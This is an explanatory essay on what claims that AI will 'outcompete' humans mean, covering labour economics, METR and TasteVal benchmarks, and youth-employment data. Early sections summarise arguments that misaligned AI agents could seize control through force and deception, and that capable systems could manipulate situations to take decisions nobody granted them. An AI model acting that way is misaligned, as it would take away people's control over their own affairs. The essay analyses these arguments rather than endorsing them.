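# What It Means for AI to Outcompete Humans

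## What a claim that AI will outcompete humans leaves unsaid

Many arguments about the long-term effects of artificial intelligence (AI) include the prediction that AI systems will *outcompete* humans. The phrase appears in writing about jobs, where machines do the work for less than a person would accept, and in evolutionary arguments, where AI systems multiply and people become fewer. It also appears in the literature on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. The version in business advice is usually a warning that people who use AI will beat people who don't.

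Outcompeting a rival means gaining something that the rival loses or fails to get as a result. The claim "AI will outcompete humans" doesn't specify what AI gains, how it gains it, or how humans fare afterwards, so two people can agree with it and expect quite different futures.

Most claims that AI will outcompete humans concern AI agents rather than chatbots that only answer questions. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps to reach a goal, with limited supervision. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug in a program reads the files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again until the program works or its budget runs out.

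### Three published claims

PromptRiskDB's *Direct competition with humans* reproduces an entry from the AI Risk Repository, a collection of risk descriptions at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In the entry, artificial agents "directly outcompete humans" by working faster, adapting better to change and drawing on more knowledge. Human labour then becomes more expensive or less effective than artificial labour, and the outcome is "redundancies or extinction of the human labor force". "Extinction" here refers to the end of human employment. The entry does not specify whether the people would be destitute or comfortably retired. Its labels add to the confusion, because one classification places it under inequality and declining job quality and another places it under existential risks.

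A different contest is in view when Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, write that "Humans increasingly lose games to the best AI systems" and ask whether people will also lose out once AI is as adept in the real world. The argument behind the question has four steps:

1. People will build AI agents.
2. They will fail to give those agents goals compatible with human welfare.
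3. Because people build or select the agents for competence, the agents will gain the power to achieve their goals.
4. So AI systems will mostly control the future, and will direct it against human interests.

This argument is about competition for control, not wages. It depends on step 2, which describes *misaligned* AI, meaning AI whose aims or behaviour differ from what its developers and users intend. The MIT entry doesn't require misalignment, because an AI system can take a job by doing exactly what an employer wants.

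Grace and Young also list an argument from "multi-agent dynamics", in which it is hard to find a winner. Competition can produce outcomes that every party dislikes. Sometimes this happens because selection rewards whatever behaviour survives well, and sometimes because high stakes push well-meaning actors into strategies that are risky for everyone, as with nuclear weapons in the twentieth century. AI, the argument goes, will make such competitions more intense. Humans may be on every side of them. (Grace and Young's own counterargument is that nobody knows which way AI will push the large number of competitive situations in the world.)

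Figures on job losses would be directly relevant to the MIT entry, but they would be very weak evidence that misaligned agents could seize power or that an arms race between states will end badly.

### The questions that complete a claim

Five questions turn the slogan into something a person could check.

- *Who are the rivals?* "AI" and "humans" rarely face each other as two teams. A translator loses work to a firm that has bought an AI service, and the firm's owners are people. Grace and Young mention a possibility that turns the usual picture round: users could make AI systems compete with one another for their custom, in which case the AI systems are the rivals and people hand out the prize.
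- *What do they compete for?* Some prizes are rival resources, such as land or electricity, of which one user's share is unavailable to others. A kilowatt-hour that runs a data centre cannot also heat a house. Plenty of what AI produces is different: my copy of a useful program does nothing to yours.
- *What decides the winner?* An employer looks at cost and quality. In a war, neither matters except as a means to force. Under selection the test is *fitness*, the rate at which a variant is copied or otherwise spreads compared with other variants in its population, and a variant can spread without being good at anything its makers care about.
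- *What happens to the loser?* The answer can be anything from a pay cut to death.
- *Can people change the rules?* A parliament can tax AI labour or reserve some jobs for humans. Evolutionary versions of the claim, such as Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection favours AI systems over people, tend to treat the rules as much harder to alter.

The table applies the questions to the five contests people most often have in mind. Its entries describe what each claim would have to mean, not whether it is true.

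| Contest | Rivals | Prize | What decides the winner | What happens to the loser | Can people change the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | Workers, and firms that use AI in their place | Paid work | The cost of getting the same result | Lower pay or no job; poverty for those without other income | Yes, through taxes, labour law, and who owns the AI |
| Selection | Variants of AI systems, against one another and perhaps against people | Copies, funding, continued operation | Fitness | Shrinking numbers or influence; in the extreme case, disappearance | Yes, for as long as people choose which variants to reproduce |
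| Resources | AI systems or their owners, and everyone who needs the same inputs | Land, energy, water and other rival resources | Ability to pay, or to seize | Higher prices or displacement; in the extreme case, too little to live on | Yes, while someone can enforce property law or rationing |
| Conflict | Misaligned AI agents, and the people who oppose them | Control over events | Force, deception, planning and preparation | Disempowerment or extinction | Mostly beforehand, in deciding what to build and what to connect it to |
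| Users and non-users | People, firms or states with AI, and those without it | Jobs, customers, territory, political power | Who gains more from using AI | Whatever human losers suffer, from a lost sale to a lost war | Yes, although each rival may fear to hold back alone |

None of the rivals in the last row is an AI. The row belongs here because writers easily slip into this claim when discussing competition from AI. A human still has the job if "someone using AI will take your job," but the warning sounds much like "AI will take your job."

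One contest can also lead to another. A company with cheap AI labour might drive a competitor out of business (users and non-users), leave the competitor's staff without work (wages) and spend the profits on power stations (resources). Anyone who argues from such a sequence has to defend every step, because each is a contest for something different, often between different rivals.

### Poverty, disempowerment and extinction

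"Losing" covers three outcomes that differ in kind as well as in severity.

Poverty means having too little income or property to live decently. It can kill, but poor people may keep their votes and legal rights, and others can relieve their poverty by giving them money.

*Disempowerment* is a lasting loss of humans' ability to influence what happens to them and to the world. It needn't involve poverty. Grace and Young illustrate one route to it with the coronation of Henry VI of England: a child monarch has official power and every material comfort, but struggles to act in his own interests because his advisers are so much more competent. In the AI version, which requires no attack on humans, people hand over one decision after another because AI systems decide better, until few decisions that matter are left to people. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, a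 catalogue by the research group where Grace works, adds that capable systems could also manipulate the situation to take decisions that nobody meant to give them. The standard reply is that people already own software far superior to themselves at many tasks and do not seem to lose power by owning it. This reply works for today's route planners and spreadsheets, but it is weaker for a system that also chooses the goals, or that its owner can no longer check.

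Extinction is the death of every human being. AI Impacts groups it with a drastic loss of influence over the long-run future, as two forms of existential catastrophe. That is reasonable for a catalogue of dangers, but the two need to be kept separate when weighing evidence. The argument that a more capable "species" must come to dominate often uses gorillas as an example. Grace and Young respond that powerful countries have controlled weaker ones without wiping them out, and that most colonies eventually regained their independence. This counts against the idea that being less capable leads directly to extinction. It doesn't count against disempowerment, since colonies did lose control of their affairs, often for generations.

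### Outperforming and outcompeting

To *outperform* someone is to do a given task better, faster or more cheaply, whether or not anything is at stake between the two. Chess engines outperform every human player, but that takes nothing from the players unless engines compete for the same prizes. If a tournament let engines enter and paid them, the human players would win no prize money. Organisers keep engines out, and professional chess carries on. The outcome here depends on the answer to the fifth question, about changing the rules, and very little on the engine's strength.

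AI Impacts makes a similar point about the vague phrase "superior cognitive abilities". Calculators are superior to all humans at sums, but they do not dominate anyone. Somebody who wants to infer dominance from superiority therefore has to specify which abilities confer dominance.

One party can also outcompete another without outperforming it. Suppose a data centre outbids a town's households for electricity because its owner has more money. It has outcompeted the households in the strict sense, since it gained something they failed to get, but it hasn't outperformed them at any task. Superior performance is therefore neither enough for outcompeting someone nor always necessary. It matters a great deal in competition for wages, and perhaps less in competition for resources, where money can substitute for skill.

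### How well AI performs against skilled people

The most widely cited measure of AI performance against human workers is the *time horizon*, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take to complete tasks that the model succeeds on half of the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

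METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do self-contained tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In its usual form the curve is

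P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon and β governs how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. Take β = 1 purely for illustration, and a model with a two-hour horizon. It would complete an eight-hour task 20% of the time, and to get 80% reliability its user would have to stick to tasks of half an hour. A horizon of two hours is therefore a long way from dependable work at two hours. In practice the successes are also lumpy. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

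In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour, and it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. METR had needed new, harder tasks with checkable answers because its older set gave unreliable readings above 16 hours. On the new tasks, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days of skilled labour. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled humans it tested.

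METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a stated two hours might be 52 minutes or more than four and a half hours.

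METR's tasks mostly test whether an agent can carry out a well-specified job. Research also takes judgement about what to try next, and *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) isolates one part of that judgement. It uses eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. A "Researcher", either a human expert or the model under test, proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, does all the programming. Each run has 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a data-centre chip, and at most 120 hours of elapsed time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt on each problem as the baseline.

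Their score is a ratio of computing time. If the expert needs 40 hours on the chip to reach a certain result and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best of 20 models, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because multipliers on individual problems often differed by orders of magnitude. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for a run with an expert, and most of the difference was pay. The leading models' speed at reaching good results has improved faster than the quality of their final results. Their multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results, regardless of the computing used, has doubled only every 14.6 months.

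The experts kept some advantages. The strongest of them began by measuring how much results varied by chance from run to run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The experts showed no advantage in originality, since none of the human submissions or the 540 model submissions contained a component new to the literature.

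### What the tests leave out

Both tests favour problems with a clear measure of success. TasteVal does not test the choice of which problem is worth solving, which is arguably the larger part of research judgement. METR's November work did include some judgement tasks, and AI did worse on those. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. But the gap is closing. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

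Jobs differ even more from the test conditions. METR's human testers started each task without prior context, like a new hire or a freelancer, whereas an experienced employee knows the project, the colleagues and what the client really wants. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on work that their own research institute, Epoch AI, does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded it as they would grade a colleague's. The leading models scored 65% on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

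OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how the company's researchers use coding agents. In October 2026, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of assignments that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For assignments of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success depended heavily on the kind of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to users. Agents can also be expensive to run. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported researchers running up as much as $23,000 a day in computing bills for coding agents.

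The technology writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that time horizons are badly misleading. Naam calculates that, at 80% reliability, METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as the ones OpenAI observed in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are somewhat uncertain because the METR-style figures are converted from a general index of AI capability rather than measured directly. A large gap is still plausible, and METR has warned readers to expect one because its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work. The charts show fast improvement at well-specified technical tasks, but they don't measure how much of a job AI can do.

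Even a perfect test of job performance would measure whether AI outperforms humans, not whether it outcompetes them, because the two sides aren't competing for anything. METR's contractors and the AI agents never bid for the same contract. TasteVal's experts were less efficient than Opus 5.5, but Jaffe and Sherburn still paid them for the work. Whether AI would take those experts' jobs depends on what it costs to check the AI's work, whether cheaper research leads laboratories to want more researchers or fewer, and what else the experts could do for a living. The outcome of a conflict would depend on how AI agents fare against people trying to stop them, and neither test includes an opponent.

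Jaffe and Sherburn also barred their experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret the results. That makes sense in a test of the model alone, but few researchers now work without such help. An expert working with Opus 5.5 might do better than Opus 5.5 alone, perhaps by enough to justify a salary, but we can't tell from the published multiplier of 2.3.

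## Competing for wages: what economic theory implies

An expert who works with Opus 5.5 keeps a salary only if the employer gains more by paying the expert than by buying more computing time. The theory of comparative advantage shows that even someone who is worse at everything has something worth selling, but it sets no lower limit on what they will be paid for it.

### Comparative advantage

A producer has a *comparative advantage* in a good when it gives up less of other goods to make it than other producers do. Even a producer who is worse at everything can have one. Suppose an AI system can process 100 invoices or write 20 letters in an hour, while a person can process 10 invoices or write 5 letters. The AI system is faster at both jobs, but it gives up five invoices for every letter it writes, while the person gives up only two. The person therefore has the comparative advantage in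 letters. A firm that has one hour of each and needs five letters should have the person write them, because the AI system can then process 100 invoices. If the AI system wrote the letters, the two would process only 85 invoices between them.

The person's pay depends on the price of the AI system's time. Suppose anyone can rent the system for $0.10 an hour, for as many hours as they like. Using it to process an invoice then costs $0.001, so no employer will pay a person who processes ten invoices an hour more than $0.01 an hour. Using it to write a letter costs $0.005, so a person who writes five letters an hour can earn at most $0.025 an hour. The person earns more by writing letters, where they have a comparative advantage, but neither job would pay enough to buy food.

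If AI time were scarce and cost $100 an hour, the same person could earn up to $25 an hour from letters. The person's relative abilities determine which job they should do, but the most that job can pay depends on the price of AI time. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) makes the general point that comparative advantage lets humans and machines gain from trading, but humans' terms of trade, meaning what they get in return for their work, may still deteriorate badly. Much of the dispute among economists is therefore about how expensive AI labour will be relative to the things people need to buy.

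### Barnett's argument: land is fixed

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, considers *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which in the economic models here means technology that can do every kind of valuable work, given enough computing power. A *subsistence wage* is the lowest wage on which a person can stay alive. The argument uses a standard production function:

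Y = A · L^a · K^b · W^c

Y is total output, A is the level of technology, L is labour and K is capital such as factories and roads. W is land, which stands in for any input that investment cannot increase. The exponents add up to one, so doubling every input, land included, would double output. In a competitive market the wage equals the extra output from one more unit of labour:

wage = a · A · L^(a−1) · K^b · W^c

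If AGI is a perfect substitute for a human worker, every running copy adds to L. Suppose a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, technology stays constant, and both labour and capital increase 100-fold. The wage then changes by a factor of 100^(−0.4) × 100^0.3 = 100^(−0.1), or about 0.63. This is a pay cut of about 37%, even though output rises to about 63 times its previous level.

Wages could fall faster in the short run, because copies of an AGI can multiply as quickly as factories can make the hardware, while a railway network takes decades to double. If labour grows a hundredfold before capital grows at all, the wage drops by 84%. But AGI would also speed up construction and research, and in the first example a 58% improvement in technology would cancel the whole loss. Barnett therefore thinks wages could hold up, or rise, for many years after AGI arrives.

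The long-run argument for falling wages is that technology cannot improve forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10^129, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, adding workers lowers wages because more of them share the same land and energy, as happened when populations grew before the Industrial Revolution. Back then, wages stopped falling at subsistence because hunger reduced the number of workers. With AGI, they would stop falling at the cost of running an AGI, which could be much lower than the cost of feeding a person.

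Korinek puts average pay in advanced economies at roughly 20 times subsistence, so wages would have to fall by a factor of 20 to reach it. With the exponents above and constant technology, that would require labour and capital to grow together about ten-trillion-fold. If land's exponent were 0.3, growth of about 22,000-fold would be enough. If labour grew alone, it would have to grow about 1,800-fold. The long-run argument is therefore very sensitive to how much land and energy matter in an economy of AGIs, which nobody knows.

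Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These are personal judgements, which also allow for laws that protect human jobs and for customers who prefer to deal with people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, repeats the figures as though economic models had produced them. Barnett also warns that wages are not the same as welfare, since people could live comfortably on dividends, government payments or charity.

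### Restrepo's model: compute grows without limit

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a more optimistic conclusion about wages while assuming an equally powerful AGI. In the model, either people or computers can do any type of work. Replacing one unit of human work takes a finite amount of *compute*, or computing capacity, which varies by task. Total compute grows without limit.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck* work, which plausibly includes energy, food, logistics and science, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. *Supplementary* work, such as crafts or hospitality, can stay at the same level while everything else grows. AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it too. If only humans did one kind, its quantity would stay fixed and hold back the whole economy. So AI doesn't specialise in a few tasks and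 leave the rest to people, as a loose reading of comparative advantage might suggest. It is like a large enough country in textbook trade theory, which makes both goods and sets their relative price.

From then on, a worker is worth the compute that the worker saves. Restrepo measures this in *compute-equivalent units* (CEU): the compute needed to replicate a person in the most computationally demanding task that the person's skill covers. The wage is

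W = A · CEU

where W now stands for the wage, not land, and A is the output from one extra unit of compute. People whose supplementary work stays in human hands earn less than this, because at any higher wage it would be cheaper to automate them.

If all work is bottleneck work, total output is A times the sum of machine compute and the workers' combined CEU. As machine compute grows while the workers' CEU does not, labour's share of income tends to zero. If there are 4 billion workers, each equivalent to 10^16 operations per second, the bottom of the range that Restrepo cites for a human brain, their combined CEU is 4×10^25. Their share of income would then fall to about 1% when total compute reached 4×10^27. That is about four million times the 10^21 that Restrepo gives for the world's capacity, based on an estimate for early 2023. This calculation uses the brain's compute as a stand-in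 for what an AI system would need to do the same job, which might be far more or far less.

Yet average wages end up at least as high as before AGI. To prove it, Restrepo imagines a zone without AGI:

1. A representative 1% of the workforce moves to the zone and produces exactly as people did before AGI. It makes 1% of what the old economy made, which equals 1% of the old total wages.
2. The rest of the economy loses what those workers were adding to it, which equals 1% of the new total wages.
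3. A competitive economy already arranges production efficiently, so the move can't raise output.
4. The loss must therefore be at least as large as the gain, and the new total wages at least as large as the old.

The proof covers workers as a group, so particular occupations can still lose. If compute is the scarce factor during the transition, wages change gradually. If slow progress in algorithms limits automation instead, an occupation can earn a large premium while at least one of its tasks is beyond AI, then lose that premium abruptly once AI can do them all.

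Cheap compute can lower wages across the board only if something other than compute and labour is scarce. This qualifies the warning in Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* that the floor under wages drops if compute becomes cheap enough. In Restrepo's model, if algorithms improved so that every task took half as much compute, each worker's CEU would halve, but each unit of compute would produce twice as much, so wages would not change. A worker does lose when AI becomes more efficient at that worker's tasks but not at others.

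### Why the two models disagree about wages

Barnett's function contains such a scarce input, land, which Restrepo's model omits. If land's exponent in Barnett's function is zero and capital's is 0.4, multiplying labour and capital by 100 leaves the wage unchanged. Restrepo acknowledges that a zone without AGI would have to compete with the AGI economy for land and energy, and that the proof would then fail. Restrepo responds that AGI would help expand the supply of these inputs, and that even if it didn't, total income from wages and land would still rise.

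Barnett's function shows how unevenly that sum could be divided. If total output before AGI is 100, wages are 60 and rent on land is 10. After labour and capital grow a hundredfold, the same human workers earn 38 and the rent is 631. Humans' combined income from work and land rises almost tenfold if they own the land, but workers who own no land are 37% poorer.

In *Discussion*, a reply published in the same volume as Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question the chapter's baseline as well as the missing land. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no compute. People today already live with partial automation, and it is unclear whether they would gain from moving to full automation. In the past, wages have fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job.

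Korinek's scenarios, from earlier work with Donghyun Suh, show what that path might look like. In the baseline, automation is complete within 20 years. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete, while the economy goes on to grow by 18% a year. If full automation takes only five years, wages begin to collapse in the third. In another scenario, AI quickly automates a large batch of tasks, but an endless supply of harder ones remains for people. Wages collapse, then recover as capital accumulates. These scenarios are consistent with Restrepo's proof, because a wage can be higher than it would be in a world without computers and still be much lower than it was ten years earlier.

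Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute will keep growing as Restrepo assumes. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003, but only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. The specialised chips used for AI have improved faster, though they face the same physical limits. If growth in compute slows, workers could spend most of their lives in the transition, and its ups and downs would matter more to them than where wages finally settle.

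### Tabarrok's case for lasting wages

In *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, the economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) argued that human work would keep its value. Critics replied that it might still be worth less than the cost of staying alive. Tabarrok's follow-up, *What About The Horses?* (2025), rejects Barnett's starting assumption that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour. Perfect substitution would require AI to replace workers at the same rate in every task, so a system that replaces ten programmers would also have to replace exactly ten mechanics and ten piano teachers. In reality, the rate varies enormously between tasks. When the rate varies, adding AI labour increases what people can produce, because each person who takes on a task frees AI systems for the work at which they are furthest ahead.

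Tabarrok concedes that this isn't enough to raise wages, since the price of what people make could fall faster than their output rises. The case therefore rests on two further claims. One is that new technology and more capital will make people more productive, as tractors did for farmers. The other is that people own the AI systems and will spend part of the proceeds on things humans provide. Google made research far quicker, but people spend little of the resulting income on Google and much of it on restaurants and health care.

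The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily employers can replace one kind of labour with another, and is infinite for perfect substitutes. Tabarrok puts it at a little under 2 between workers with and without a college degree. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI reduces labour's share of income when the elasticity between AI and labour is above 1. It reduces the wage only when the elasticity is above 1/α, where α is the weight of ordinary capital in production. If α is one third, the threshold is 3, so at an elasticity of 2 more AI raises wages while reducing labour's share.

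This supports Tabarrok as long as existing estimates of the elasticity remain a good guide, which they might not under AGI. In Restrepo's model, the exchange rate between human work and compute already differs from task to task, but wages still have a ceiling because AI can do every task at some finite cost. Wages can rise above that ceiling only if there is work that AI cannot do at any cost, or if customers insist on a human.

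Readers of the follow-up on the forum LessWrong made a similar point. One noted that a human body needs about 100 watts, and asked what happens when an AI system that is better at everything runs on 10. The money for one person's upkeep could then run ten AI systems. Another pointed out that raising a new worker takes about 20 years and $300,000, whereas starting another copy of an AI takes about 20 minutes. Tabarrok's argument assumes that a person who takes on a task frees up scarce AI labour, but this matters little if another AI system is always available for less than the cost of the person's food.

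Tabarrok also expects people to keep inventing new tasks for themselves. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes how that could fail. In its model, doing a task produces data that AI can use to learn it. If tasks are complements, the economy shifts towards work where data is scarce, and people do most of that work. This shift helps wages for a while, but it also produces the missing data, and in the long run wages stagnate.

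The claim about spending holds up better. The reader who raised the 100 watts accepted that owners of capital might keep paying for a human touch even if robots were superhuman. Korinek lists sport, religious services, therapy and childcare among the jobs where customers may care that the provider is human, but expects demand for many of them to shrink as AI services improve and people get used to them. Another reader questioned whether humans would still own the AI systems. The number of people such jobs could support is an open question that none of these models resolves.

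### When firms of people compete with firms of AI

People mostly work in teams, and a team can be much better than any of its members. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models competition between human teams and teams of AI copies. All three authors work at Google DeepMind, and they stress that their results are not forecasts.

Their worked example has 14 workers. Six coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and six writers score the reverse. Two coordinators score 1 for both but help larger teams work together. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores, which is low if either average is low, so a coder working alone has a competence of 1.8, while an equal mix of coders and writers has a competence of 5. Before AI arrives, the coders and writers earn 4.15 each and the coordinators 2.41, in units where one AI copy costs 1 to run.

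Now firms can also rent copies of an AI system that is only as capable as the average person working alone. The human teams are still more than twice as competent as the AI system, and all 14 people keep their jobs. But coders and writers now earn 2.90, and coordinators 1.30. The human teams could charge high prices before because skilled people were scarce, and competition from AI firms pushes those prices down to the cost of running the AI. In this example, people lose income to AI even though their teams outperform it, and employment figures would not show the loss.

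Who benefits from further progress in AI depends on which skills improve. If the AI system becomes better than every human at coding and writing but no better at coordinating, coordinators earn more than specialists (0.48 against 0.39), because a coordinator makes a team of capable AI copies more productive. If instead it becomes so good at coordinating that bigger AI firms are always more productive, a single giant AI firm takes over the main market. All the coders and writers still have work in a smaller niche market, but some coordinators lose their jobs. AI is some way from that point. Imas and colleagues cite estimates implying that doubling a team of AI agents raises its output by only 40% to 60%.

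Jobs can disappear gradually or all at once. To show this, Imas and colleagues assume that people will not work for less than an AI copy costs. Where people and AI work in the same firm, the firm gradually replaces its specialists as the AI system improves. Where they work in separate firms, all 12 specialists keep their jobs until AI firms become the cheaper producers, and then all 12 lose them together, so stable employment would be poor evidence that their jobs are safe.

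Average pay can be just as misleading. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) finds that near full automation, workers' total income can shrink because humans have fewer jobs, even while pay in those jobs holds steady or rises.

### Four outcomes for workers

"AI will outcompete workers" could mean any of four things, and each needs stronger assumptions than the one before.

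The mildest is *lower relative income*. Workers receive a smaller share of what the economy produces, but they need not be any poorer. Barnett's and Restrepo's models both have this result, and it can begin long before full automation. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that more automation would now reduce labour's share but raise average wages. It would also increase inequality, because capital ownership is so uneven.

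*Lower wages* means that people can buy less with their pay than before. This can happen to workers in general only if AI labour grows faster than the capital it works with, is limited by fixed resources, or removes the premium that scarce human skills now earn. Wages could fall in some occupations even if Restrepo is right about the average.

*Wages below subsistence* would require a much larger fall, about twentyfold for the average worker in a rich country, though less for low-paid workers. Wages would not have to fall as far if the owners of AI bid up the price of the land and energy used to produce food.

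*Destitution* further requires that people lack property and that nobody supports them. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) gives the example of a household with low skills but substantial wealth, which automation hurts less because the household also has income from capital. Support for those without wealth need not be expensive. In the example based on Barnett's function, a transfer of about 0.35% of the new output would make up for all the wages workers had lost.

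Whether workers would get that transfer is a political question. Thompson and colleagues worry that shareholders in AGI companies could gain overwhelming political power while many people might depend on redistribution to live. Barnett does not rule out that even humans who own property could lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

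## Competing for wages: what employment data show

Economists can observe who gets hired in occupations where AI already does some of the work, though they can't yet observe an economy where it does all of it. The largest changes so far have been among people at the start of their careers. Economists still disagree about how much of the change AI has caused.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

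The most detailed US evidence comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, a payroll company, on a fixed set of firms that together employ 3.5 to 5 million people. It sorts occupations into fifths by *exposure*, a rating of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could speed up. Software developers and customer service staff are highly exposed, while nursing aides are not. A high rating means that AI could help with the work, whether or not anyone is using it.

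Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three fifths. If the exposed group had kept pace, every 100 jobs would have become 110 instead of 89, a shortfall of 19%. That shortfall was 15% in July 2025. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reported a relative decline of 16%, but that figure came from a regression that controlled for firm-wide shocks, so it isn't comparable with the 19%.

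Experienced workers show no such gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%. Total employment in the sample rose by 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth it rose by 4%, because workers under 26 are too small a group to change the total much.

The decline comes from reduced hiring. Separations, which include both resignations and dismissals, became less common in more and less exposed occupations alike. The typical person who loses out is therefore a 24-year-old who isn't hired, rather than one who is dismissed.

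Employment growth also varies with how people use AI. The AI company Anthropic classifies conversations with its model Claude by whether the model does a task for the user or helps the user do it. Where doing the task for the user was one standard deviation more common, employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 was about 10 percentage points lower. Where helping the user was more common, employment grew slightly faster among workers over 40, with no clear change among young workers.

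Base salaries have hardly changed, and they followed similar trends in occupations exposed and less exposed to AI. However, the data omit bonuses and shares, which make up a large part of pay in many exposed jobs.

The result is less certain for the economy as a whole than for office work. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment growth differed between the most and least exposed fifths by 13 percentage points in the ADP data, but by only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The 2-point difference could be due to chance. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources nearly agree, at 23 and 21 points. They disagree mostly about education, health and public administration.

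### Graduates, French contracts and foreign affiliates

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent US graduates. They used the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, and defined recent graduates as people aged 22 to 25 who have a bachelor's degree and have left education. Because unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, they compared June to August 2026 with the same months of the previous four years. They also compared the group with older graduates and with young people without degrees, and again found no significant rise. The official unemployment rate leaves out people who want a job but have not looked for one recently. Including them raised the rate by nearly two points, but there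 was still no significant increase in 2026.

In October 2026 the Banque de France, the French central bank, published *Generative AI*, a study of permanent employment contracts by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues. It found that since the end of 2022 permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations whose tasks generative AI can most easily perform or assist. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reported a 28% fall in junior hiring in office occupations, and Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reported 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But terminations of contracts also fell, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

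Exposure ratings can't show whether a particular employer uses AI. In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) inferred adoption from job advertisements that mention generative AI, using data on 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records in 41 countries. They compared foreign affiliates of companies that had adopted AI with similar affiliates of companies that had not, presumably because a parent company's decision depends less on conditions in the affiliate's own labour market. The junior share of the workforce fell in the adopters' affiliates, mainly because those affiliates employed more senior staff. For example, if a firm with 30 juniors and 70 seniors adds 20 seniors, its junior share drops from 30% to 25% even though no junior has lost a job.

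### How these results can all hold

The four studies measure different things in different groups.

| Study | Outcome | Group | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Number of people employed | US workers aged 22–25 in exposed occupations | The same age group in less exposed occupations, since November 2022 |
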